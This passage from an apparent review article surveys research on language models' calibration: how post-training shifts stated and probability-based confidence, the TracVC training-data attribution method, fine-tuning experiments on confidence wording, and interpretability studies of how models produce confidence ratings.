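| Wang and colleagues | Answer probability | Supervised fine-tuning on known questions |
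| Leng and colleagues | Stated | Reward models that favour high confidence |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Answer probability and stated | Post-training as a whole, made worse by the chat template |

All the studies that examined preference optimisation found that it makes models overconfident. The findings on supervised fine-tuning are less consistent. It did little harm to the calibration of the Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, but it doubled the share of Tülu 3's confident answers that were wrong. The two models differed in both training data and base model, and the results by Wang and colleagues suggest that the data could matter a great deal. Nobody has yet varied the data, the training method and the number of epochs within one model family while measuring all three kinds of confidence.

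### Cases where calibration improves

Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models on sorting users' requests into categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. They measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Among eight pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the fine-tuned version had a higher ECE in five and a lower one in three:

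| Model | ECE, base | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |

The confidence measure was rough. It used the probability of the text the model generated, which depends on the length of the category's name, and that text may not name a valid category. The study also covers only one dataset.

The base models' scores help explain the result. The base Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.396 on this task but only 0.066 on MMLU in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The prompt for this task listed 60 categories and gave no worked examples, which was unfamiliar to a model that had only learned to continue text. A base model seems to be well calibrated only when the task resembles its training text or the prompt shows it what to do. Otherwise, post-training can improve calibration by teaching the model to follow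 the instructions.

Fine-tuning can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence while making its answer probabilities less calibrated. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. The expected calibration error (ECE) of answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, but the ECE of stated confidence fell in six.

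On a set of easy science questions, for example, Llama's average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%. The ECE fell from 33% to 8.5% because the average went from 33 points too low to 8 points too high. On MMLU, where the model was right less often, stating about 90% confidence made its calibration worse.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that post-training nearly always worsened the calibration of stated confidence. They asked for the model's confidence in every option, including the three wrong ones, so higher confidence made calibration worse. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, which was usually right, so higher confidence often improved calibration.

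Confidence estimated by sampling several responses may remain well calibrated after post-training in some settings. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long responses to science and maths questions from fine-tuned and reasoning models. Agreement between the final answers of ten responses to the same question was well calibrated, while stated confidence and scores based on token probabilities were not.

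That result conflicts with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, and with the false answers that kept recurring in *The Alignment Paradox*. The type of question may be part of the reason. When a model works through a long problem ten times, it can make different mistakes, so agreement among its answers is some evidence that they are correct. When it recalls a birthplace, there may be no intermediate steps to vary, and it can answer "Uppsala" ten times whether or not that is correct. How calibration is measured also matters. One of the main comparisons by Müller and colleagues uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if every confidence score is 20 points too high.

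The same study found that in most model families, post-training pushed nearly all the probability onto one multiple-choice answer. Mistral's models were an exception, although Mistral-7B became less calibrated in the studies by Huang and Proskurina. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on an answer early in their reasoning and gave it almost all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options for longer, and their calibration was often as good as the base models' or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are responsible, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training details.

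### Frontier models

Almost all comparisons between base and fine-tuned versions use open models, most with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Developers of closed frontier models rarely give outsiders access to the base version, and they seldom publish calibration results. One exception is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which showed that calibration got worse after post-training.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none, although each document gave results for dozens of other tests. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review dates from the first half of 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

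Outside researchers can still measure a closed model's stated confidence, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. They can find that the model is overconfident, but without the base version to compare it with, they can't tell how much of the overconfidence comes from post-training.

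## Does stated confidence come from the facts or from the wording in the training data?

When researchers change the confidence wording in a model's training examples, the model starts to use the new percentages or hedges. It can also learn to use them selectively, for example by hedging more when its own answers are inconsistent. The source of the numbers is less clear when nobody has trained the model to state its confidence, and the main attempt to trace them to ordinary training data was inconclusive.

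### The imitation hypothesis

According to the imitation hypothesis, a model states "95%" because that number often appears in similar places in people's writing and in training examples, whether or not the model has learned the fact. If so, it would state 95% confidence in its answer about Edda Malmqvist's birthplace whether it answered Växjö or Uppsala.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, suggested an early version of this idea. They added phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's" to trivia questions and had GPT-3 complete the answer. On average, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases of doubt and 40% after phrases of certainty.

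To find out why, they searched The Pile, a public collection of training text. In its pages from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers as in questions. People asking for help often write "I'm sure it's a simple error", so confident wording is a poor sign that a correct answer will follow.

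Percentages were no more reliable. Some figures, including 50%, 95% and 100%, were far more common than others, perhaps partly because scientific papers often mention a "95% confidence interval". In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", only three expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

That study tested how models respond to confidence wording in a prompt. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, studied the confidence that models state in their own answers. Five models, including GPT-4, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence.

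The rise in Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence after post-training also fits the hypothesis. Proskurina and colleagues found that it averaged 47–49% on each of their three tests before post-training and 90–92% after, although accuracy varied between the tests by 14 points or more. Post-training seems to have replaced one default level of confidence with another.

A model can become more assertive without copying assertive examples. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that base models and models with only instruction tuning used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models trained on human feedback did the opposite. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. All the newer reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored a wrong answer stated directly higher than a wrong answer with a hedge. Training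 with such a reward model would remove hedges even if the example responses contained plenty of them.

### How TracVC works

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the sources of stated confidence in the training data itself. Their method, TracVC (Tracing Verbalized Confidence), has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question, then ask for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct.
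2. Use BM25 keyword search to find ten training texts that resemble the question and answer ("content-related" texts) and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply ("confidence-related" texts). Do this separately for the pretraining and post-training data.
3. Score each text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of the model's exchange.
4. Compare every content-related text with every confidence-related text, and count how often each kind has the higher score.

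The result is the content-over-confidence ratio:

ratio = (pairs in which the content-related text scores higher) ÷ (pairs in which the confidence-related text scores higher)

Suppose a search for the Malmqvist question returned only three texts of each kind. The content-related texts score 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, and the confidence-related ones score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08. The first content-related text scores higher than all three confidence-related texts, the second scores higher than two, and the third scores higher than none. The content-related text therefore scores higher in five of the nine pairs and lower in four, so the ratio is 1.25. Raising the top score from 0.30 to 0.90 would not change the ratio, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

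A ratio of 1.25 corresponds to 56% of pairs (1.25 ÷ (1 + 1.25)), compared with 50% for a ratio of 1.

### What the ratios were

Xia and colleagues tested 11 models and checkpoints (versions saved after different stages of post-training). They came from the OLMo, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families. The test questions came from five datasets, with 1,000 questions from each of four and 817 from TruthfulQA. These are the overall results for the three final OLMo models, with the share of pairs in which the content-related text scored higher:

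| Model | Ratio, pretraining data | Ratio, post-training data | Ratio, both | Share of pairs, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The ratio for OLMo2-13B was below 1 on all five datasets and for both sources of text, so one unusual dataset can't explain the result. Xia and colleagues conclude that this model may imitate expressions of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant content. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but only one of the three models was larger than 7B.

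The ratio did not correlate significantly with accuracy across the datasets. But the correlations were moderate, and with only five datasets per model, a real relationship could easily fail to reach significance. OLMo2-13B had a significantly higher ratio for right answers than for wrong ones, while the two smaller models showed no such pattern.

Later stages of post-training raised the ratio in some models but not in others, and seldom moved it across 1. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining probably determines whether a model's ratio is above or below 1. If so, a model learns some of its imitation from general text, before it sees any example responses.

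The comparison is too narrow to establish this. Every checkpoint had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and that stage could have determined the side instead. Testing the base models would help separate the two explanations. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of the circuits behind stated confidence, also proposes comparing pretrained, supervised and RLHF versions of the same model.

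### Does a ratio below 1 mean imitation?

A model may need confidence-related examples to learn to state its confidence well. A weather forecaster learns what "70%" means from many earlier forecasts, most of them unrelated to tomorrow's weather. A model could similarly learn from unrelated questions how to turn its internal uncertainty into a number. Confidence-related texts would then strongly influence its answers, and the ratio could be below 1 even if the model were well calibrated. Xia and colleagues did not compare the ratio with calibration error, so their results don't show that a low ratio indicates poor calibration.

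The ratio also probably doesn't measure the source of the confidence number. When Xia and colleagues removed the number from the exchange and recalculated the ratios, the results hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B, from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B and from 1.16 to 1.17 for OLMo-7B. They see this as evidence that the method is robust. But if the ratios hardly change without the number, they mostly reflect the question, the answer and the request for a probability, so they can't explain why the model wrote "0.95" instead of "0.60".

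The method also counts shared words twice. Keyword search first selects texts that share words with the exchange. TracVC then compares gradients for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. This approach comes from *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022), where the score is a sum over the words two texts share. The gradients reflect each word's context, so a shared word can count for more or less. Still, the request for a probability is 21 words long, longer than many trivia questions, and this could favour confidence-related texts. A ratio of 1 may therefore not be neutral.

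Yeh and colleagues tested their scores by removing the highest-ranked training examples, retraining the model and checking whether its predictions changed. They used text classifiers, which are much easier to retrain than a language model with billions of parameters. They also added up the scores from versions of the model saved throughout training, a step they consider crucial, whereas the TracVC formula uses only one version. Xia and colleagues did not retrain their models, and they acknowledge that influence scores for individual texts can be noisy.

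Even the same influence scores can support different conclusions, depending on how the researchers summarise them:

| Model | Kind of text that most often had the highest score | Average scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | Confidence-related | Higher for content-related texts | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | Content-related | Often higher for content-related texts | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | Confidence-related | Largely overlapping | 1.16 |

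For OLMo2-13B, the averages favour content, but the ratio points to confidence wording. For OLMo-7B, the single most influential text was usually confidence-related, but the ratio is above 1, which favours content. Xia and colleagues reasonably designed the ratio to limit the effect of extreme scores, but the evidence that OLMo2-13B imitates confidence wording depends on that choice.

### Did OLMo 2 train on the texts that TracVC searched?

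Xia and colleagues used an existing index of Dolma 1.7, a public text collection that they list as the pretraining data of both OLMo 2 models. However, the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), says most of the pretraining data came from another collection. DCLM-Baseline, a set of web pages, supplied 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens. Academic papers, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles from Dolma 1.7 supplied about 107 billion, or less than 3%. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the same sources.

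Some web pages probably appear in both collections, but many of the texts that TracVC retrieved may never have been in OLMo 2's training data. The gradient calculation produces a score for any text, whether or not the model was trained on it. If a text wasn't in the training data, its score only estimates how training on it would change the model.

The index is probably a closer match for the original OLMo-7B. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMo* that they trained the model on a sample of Dolma. They don't give a version number, but *Dolma* (2024) describes version 1.7 as a later release, so the model was probably trained on an earlier one.

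The post-training results don't have this problem, because Xia and colleagues built their own index of each model's post-training data. The two OLMo 2 models still differ in these results, with ratios of 0.80 and 1.72. Both learned from the same pretraining mix and supervised examples. Their preference and reinforcement learning data differed, but the wording they saw was largely the same. The difference in ratios must therefore come largely from something else, such as model size, details of training or the way the score behaves in different networks.

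### Changing the confidence wording in training data

Experiments that alter the training examples give more direct evidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on confidence scores with and without a little random noise. On TriviaQA, the model used only 12 different confidence values after training without noise, and 81 of the 101 possible two-decimal values from 0 to 1 after training with it. The noise changed which numbers the model used, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both cases, with an overall AUROC of 0.77 without noise and 0.76 with it.

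In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to express uncertainty in words instead of numbers. They had each model answer 5,654 questions from PopQA ten times, then added a hedge to each answer based on how many of the other samples were consistent with it. For example, an answer with 40–55% agreement was described as "possible", and one with more than 90% as "certain". They then fine-tuned each model on its own hedged answers.

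The score measures how well the hedges matched the model's consistency on other questions. A score of 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly.

| Model | Before training | Before training, when asked to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The models copied the wording closely. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained OLMo 2 13B replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This odd phrasing follows the pattern of the training examples. When the researchers replaced the hedges with others, such as "maybe" and "good chance", the model learned those just as well.

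But copying the wording alone can't explain the scores. A model that scattered the hedges at random would have scored near 0.5. The hedges also matched the 13B model's consistency on two other question sets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77, so it had learned more than which PopQA questions were difficult. This is the model whose confidence seemed least grounded in content under TracVC. It evidently had some usable information about its own uncertainty but did not express it before this training.

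The training slightly reduced the 13B model's accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on the three question sets. The hedges also reflect consistency rather than truth.

Such training doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result from a pre-registered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its self-consistency. Only changes made afterwards reversed that result.

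### Why reinforcement learning may not remove the habit

If a model learns its usual confidence numbers by imitation, rewarding it for accurate numbers can fail to correct them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled answers to maths problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Most of the time, each model stated one of a few high values, even when it was wrong, and it gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses.

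Training Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier score penalty lowered its calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. The model had mainly shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. In a simplified version of the problem, the training signal for a confidence value is:

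signal for a value = probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose "0.3" is the best number for a difficult question, with an expected reward 0.4 above the average. The signal is 0.2 if the model outputs that number half the time, but only 0.0004 if it does so once in a thousand attempts. A habit learned earlier can therefore persist even when the reward clearly favours a different number.

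The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, changes the confidence values in the training examples before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a new value halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.8, and the wrong ones get (0.6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.3. They then select equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, so the training covers the whole scale. For wrong responses, they train the model only on the confidence value, so it doesn't learn to copy the faulty reasoning.

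Training on these examples first reduced calibration error and improved discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed about the same. This shows that confidence examples have a lasting effect, but not that ordinary training data caused the original habit, because the researchers added new examples without removing old ones.

### An experiment that could settle the question

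To separate the two influences, researchers would need to vary the facts and the confidence wording independently. They could continue pretraining one base model on text about invented people, as Dang and colleagues did, and produce two versions, one trained with the birthplaces of a test group and one without them. They would then fine-tune copies of each version on one of two sets of questions about other people. Both sets would have the same answers, but the stated confidence would be 95% in one and 60% in the other.

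The table shows the confidence that each explanation, in its pure form, predicts for the test group's birthplaces:

| Birthplaces in the training text? | Confidence in the examples | Prediction if only wording matters | Prediction if only knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 95% | High |
| Yes | 60% | 60% | High |
| No | 95% | 95% | Low |
| No | 60% | 60% | Low |

The result would probably reflect both wording and knowledge, and the experiment could measure each. The difference between the 95% and 60% versions would show the effect of wording, and the difference between known and unknown birthplaces would show the effect of knowledge. Another version with varied confidence values assigned to the examples at random would show whether a model needs meaningful examples or only practice with the whole scale. Researchers would have to repeat each training run several times, because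 chance differences between runs could also shift the numbers.

This would still not show how much of the habit comes from general pretraining. To test that, researchers could train two small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without percentages and phrases of certainty, and then give both the same post-training. A first step that takes less compute would be to check TracVC by removing the confidence-related texts it ranks highest from OLMo 2's post-training data, repeating the post-training and seeing whether the stated numbers change. Neither experiment would show how a model arrives at a particular number, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigates by looking for signs of self-assessment inside the network.

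## What inside the model produces its stated confidence?

TracVC searched training texts for the source of a model's stated confidence, while other researchers look inside the network as it produces the number. When a model writes "95%" after "Uppsala", it may be reporting an assessment it has already made of that answer, or it may be producing the number largely independently of the signal that tracks whether its answers are right. The evidence supports part of each view. Models seem to assess an answer before anyone asks for a number, but that assessment is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

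### Reading activations and changing them

For every token, each layer of the network updates a list of numbers, the activations, using information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of these activations:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + constant

The h values are the activations, and the weights w define a direction in activation space. If the probe predicts well, the information is present and easy to read, but the model may not use it.

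To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and watch the output. One such intervention, called steering, adds a direction to them:

new activations = old activations + α × (average for high confidence − average for low confidence)

If adding a direction to the model's activations raises the stated number and subtracting it lowers the number, the direction affects the number. It may still represent something other than confidence, such as an instruction to be cautious. Large changes can also push a network into states that never occur naturally, so researchers make the same change at other tokens and compare the effects.

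### An assessment stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes experiments with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer, followed by a line break. They then asked for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended the prompt with "Confidence:".

The activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a confidence rating, because the request comes later. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, steering at the line break should not change the rating. The researchers tested this explanation and the alternative, that the model stores an assessment at the line break and retrieves it later.

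| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Steering at the line break moved the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30–35. |
| Replace the answer's activations with averages, then restore the original activations at one token | Restoring the line break recovered part of the original rating. Restoring the next token recovered almost none. |
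| Replace the line break's activations with those from another question | Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. |

The swaps are the most persuasive evidence because they left the question and answer in the prompt unchanged. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings caused some disruption but no comparable shift, so the line break carries information about confidence as well as about the content of the answer.

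The researchers then traced the route by blocking some tokens from drawing information from others, using a shorter prompt. Cutting the final colon off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

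Even so, blocking this route left the rating unchanged in most cases. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because information could also travel through the instructions between them. The researchers consider stored confidence the main source of the rating but not the only one. They found similar results with Qwen 2.5 7B and, for most tests, with the reasoning model Magistral Small.

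The prompt may have encouraged some of this assessment. It began with a statement that the model would see an answer it had given before, which could lead the model to check that answer even without a request for confidence. The experiment doesn't show that models assess every answer in ordinary conversation.

The stored assessment contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

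However, this extra information did not make the rating more accurate. Average token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Much of what the model adds when it assesses its answer may have little to do with whether the answer is true.

### Does a model act on its confidence?

If confidence is a real internal state, it should affect what a model does as well as the number it writes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with the decision to abstain. The first author also led the work on stored confidence. The experiment had four phases, based on 1,000 factual questions with four options each:

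1. The model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded its answer probability and, in a separate request, its stated confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which let it abstain.
3. The researchers steered the model's activations while it decided.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0% to 100%.

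In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Answer probability from the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the calibrated probability was about 77%.

GPT-4o also responded to the thresholds in the fourth phase, but it abstained more often than the instructions required. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%.

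For the steering phase, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. As it attempted more questions between those two extremes, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The steering experiment shows that the direction affects whether a model answers or abstains, but not that the same direction produces the confidence number the model reports. The direction was built from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so it may simply favour answering over abstaining.

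The evidence about stated confidence is correlational. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after accounting for answer probability. But it was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Something that influences both stated confidence and the decision to abstain is therefore only weakly related to correctness.

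A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer gave a similar result. It explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in answer probability, but it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. In the trivia experiment, activations at this point were much less informative about stated confidence. In a multiple-choice test, the model has already seen all the options by then, which may explain the difference.

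### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second view in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

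The two probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means a right angle). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a usable signal of its own accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence. This resembles the hidden factual knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found with a probe.

These figures come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so post-training can't be the only cause of the separation. But perpendicular directions can carry related information. Suppose a network has only two activations, and two probes with the perpendicular weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each read one of them. If the activations on three questions are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the probes make identical predictions. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular.

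Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of directions that predict accuracy with sets that predict stated confidence, as well as comparing single directions. The two sets overlap a little, with a strongest correlation of 0.40 overall and 0.23–0.36 in most layers. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe predicted the stated number almost as well as before, keeping 96–99% of its explanatory power.

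Part of the disagreement with the work on stored confidence comes from asking the model different questions. Miao and Ungar asked it to rate its chance of solving a problem before it tried, whereas the trivia experiment asked about an answer already written. A model could be poor at predicting its success and still assess a finished answer in some detail.

Asking for both an answer and a confidence rating changed the relation between the two signals. Miao and Ungar measured the cosine similarity again, using one direction from low to high confidence and another from low to high accuracy. It reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both, which means that activations associated with higher confidence tended to point away from those associated with higher accuracy.

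They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that effort spent on a hard problem may inflate confidence. That explanation is doubtful because they prompted the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Preparing to solve a problem might have the same effect, but so might a difference in wording.

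Steering along the confidence direction moved the base Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 18% to 86%, confirming that the direction affects stated confidence. Directions taken from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned Llama's average stated confidence was 88% without steering, 11% when steered strongly down and 96% when steered strongly up. Post-training therefore kept at least part of the mechanism that sets stated confidence.

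The direction may partly represent obedience to instructions about how cautious to be. To get a wide range of confidence ratings, Miao and Ungar gave the model the same question with different notes, some telling it to be very cautious and others to trust its reasoning. They then found the direction by contrasting the high ratings with the low ones.

### Good ranking with badly scaled numbers

A probe's estimates can seem more informative than the model's stated confidence merely because they are better scaled. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of news events would turn out right. Their main test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting with reinforcement learning. They also tested two general-purpose models from the GLM family.

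| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe had about half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence but ranked the forecasts no better. The model was overconfident. Forecasts it stated with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44%. The probe had learned a suitable scale from thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong. Replacing each stated number with the observed accuracy, such as 93% with 70%, would correct much of the error without any information from inside the network.

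The evidence that a model has information it does not report is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe also ranked the forecasts better, and this advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning already mentioned a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ranking advantage shrank after a similar check and could have been due to chance.

Sarfati and colleagues also had the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer without writing out its reasoning. Its stated confidence hardly changed. On the main test, its confidence with and without written reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend little on the written reasoning, though a reader might take that reasoning as its justification.

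A small test of newer models shows that stated confidence can rank answers very well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew 100 TriviaQA questions and removed one that was disputed. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. It was also well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.029 and 0.048 respectively.

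When DeepSeek Flash rated the same answers in a separate request, it still ranked them well (AUROC 0.920), but its calibration was much worse (ECE 0.133). It was underconfident, with an average confidence of 78% when 91% of the answers were right.

Each model made only eight or nine mistakes, so these figures are rough. They are still hard to reconcile with a strong version of the second view, because numbers unrelated to correctness would not rank answers this well. The first view also needs qualifying, because 4–9% of the ratings crossed an 80% cut-off when Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answers fixed. Retrieving a stored assessment can't explain that change, so the wording must also affect how the model turns the assessment into a number.

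### Components that push the number up

The network might add a bias during this conversion. *Wired for Overconfidence* looks for one in two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and compared how strongly the model favoured high numbers:

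preference for high confidence = average score of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average score of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

The output layer gives these scores to the first token of each number. The researchers then searched for the parts of the network that changed the model's preference among the numbers when the answer changed.

The researchers found that about 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections accounted for most of the effect. Removing them reduced the preference for high numbers by 74–79%. The important parts were mainly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same for all three sets of questions. The researchers therefore suggest that a general mechanism produces high stated confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct.

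The choice of examples leaves another explanation open. The analysis covered only wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply lowered the model's confidence. A model whose stated confidence accurately reflected a mistaken internal assessment would show the same drop. If its weights strongly favour the wrong answer, "Uppsala", its confidence should fall when a researcher substitutes the correct one, "Växjö". The components might then pass on the network's error without inflating its confidence.

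Steering the ten most important components away from high confidence greatly reduced the calibration error. These are the results for Llama on PopQA:

| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

Between 0.5 and 0.6, the ECE improved but the Brier score got worse. The stated confidences moved closer to the model's overall accuracy but probably became less informative about individual answers. The components therefore seem to carry some useful information along with any bias, and removing too much of their output removes both.

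These interventions changed activations only at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its number. The result is compatible with the model having stored an assessment earlier, since it could retrieve that assessment and still raise the number when writing it.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

The stored assessment may be real and yet represent something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The main measure was:

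gap = AUROC for predicting the later decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

The gap between how well stated confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted the truth averaged 0.16 over tests of eight models. It appeared both in reasoning models and in models that answered directly. For answer probability, the gap was only 0.015 in the four models that answered directly, so answer probability predicted the decision about as well as it predicted the truth.

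A positive gap isn't enough to show that stated confidence measures commitment. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever they think the chance of rain is above 50%. Their estimate will perfectly predict whether they take the umbrella and predict rain less well, even if the estimate is honest. A model that commits to an answer whenever its confidence passes a cut-off would produce the same pattern.

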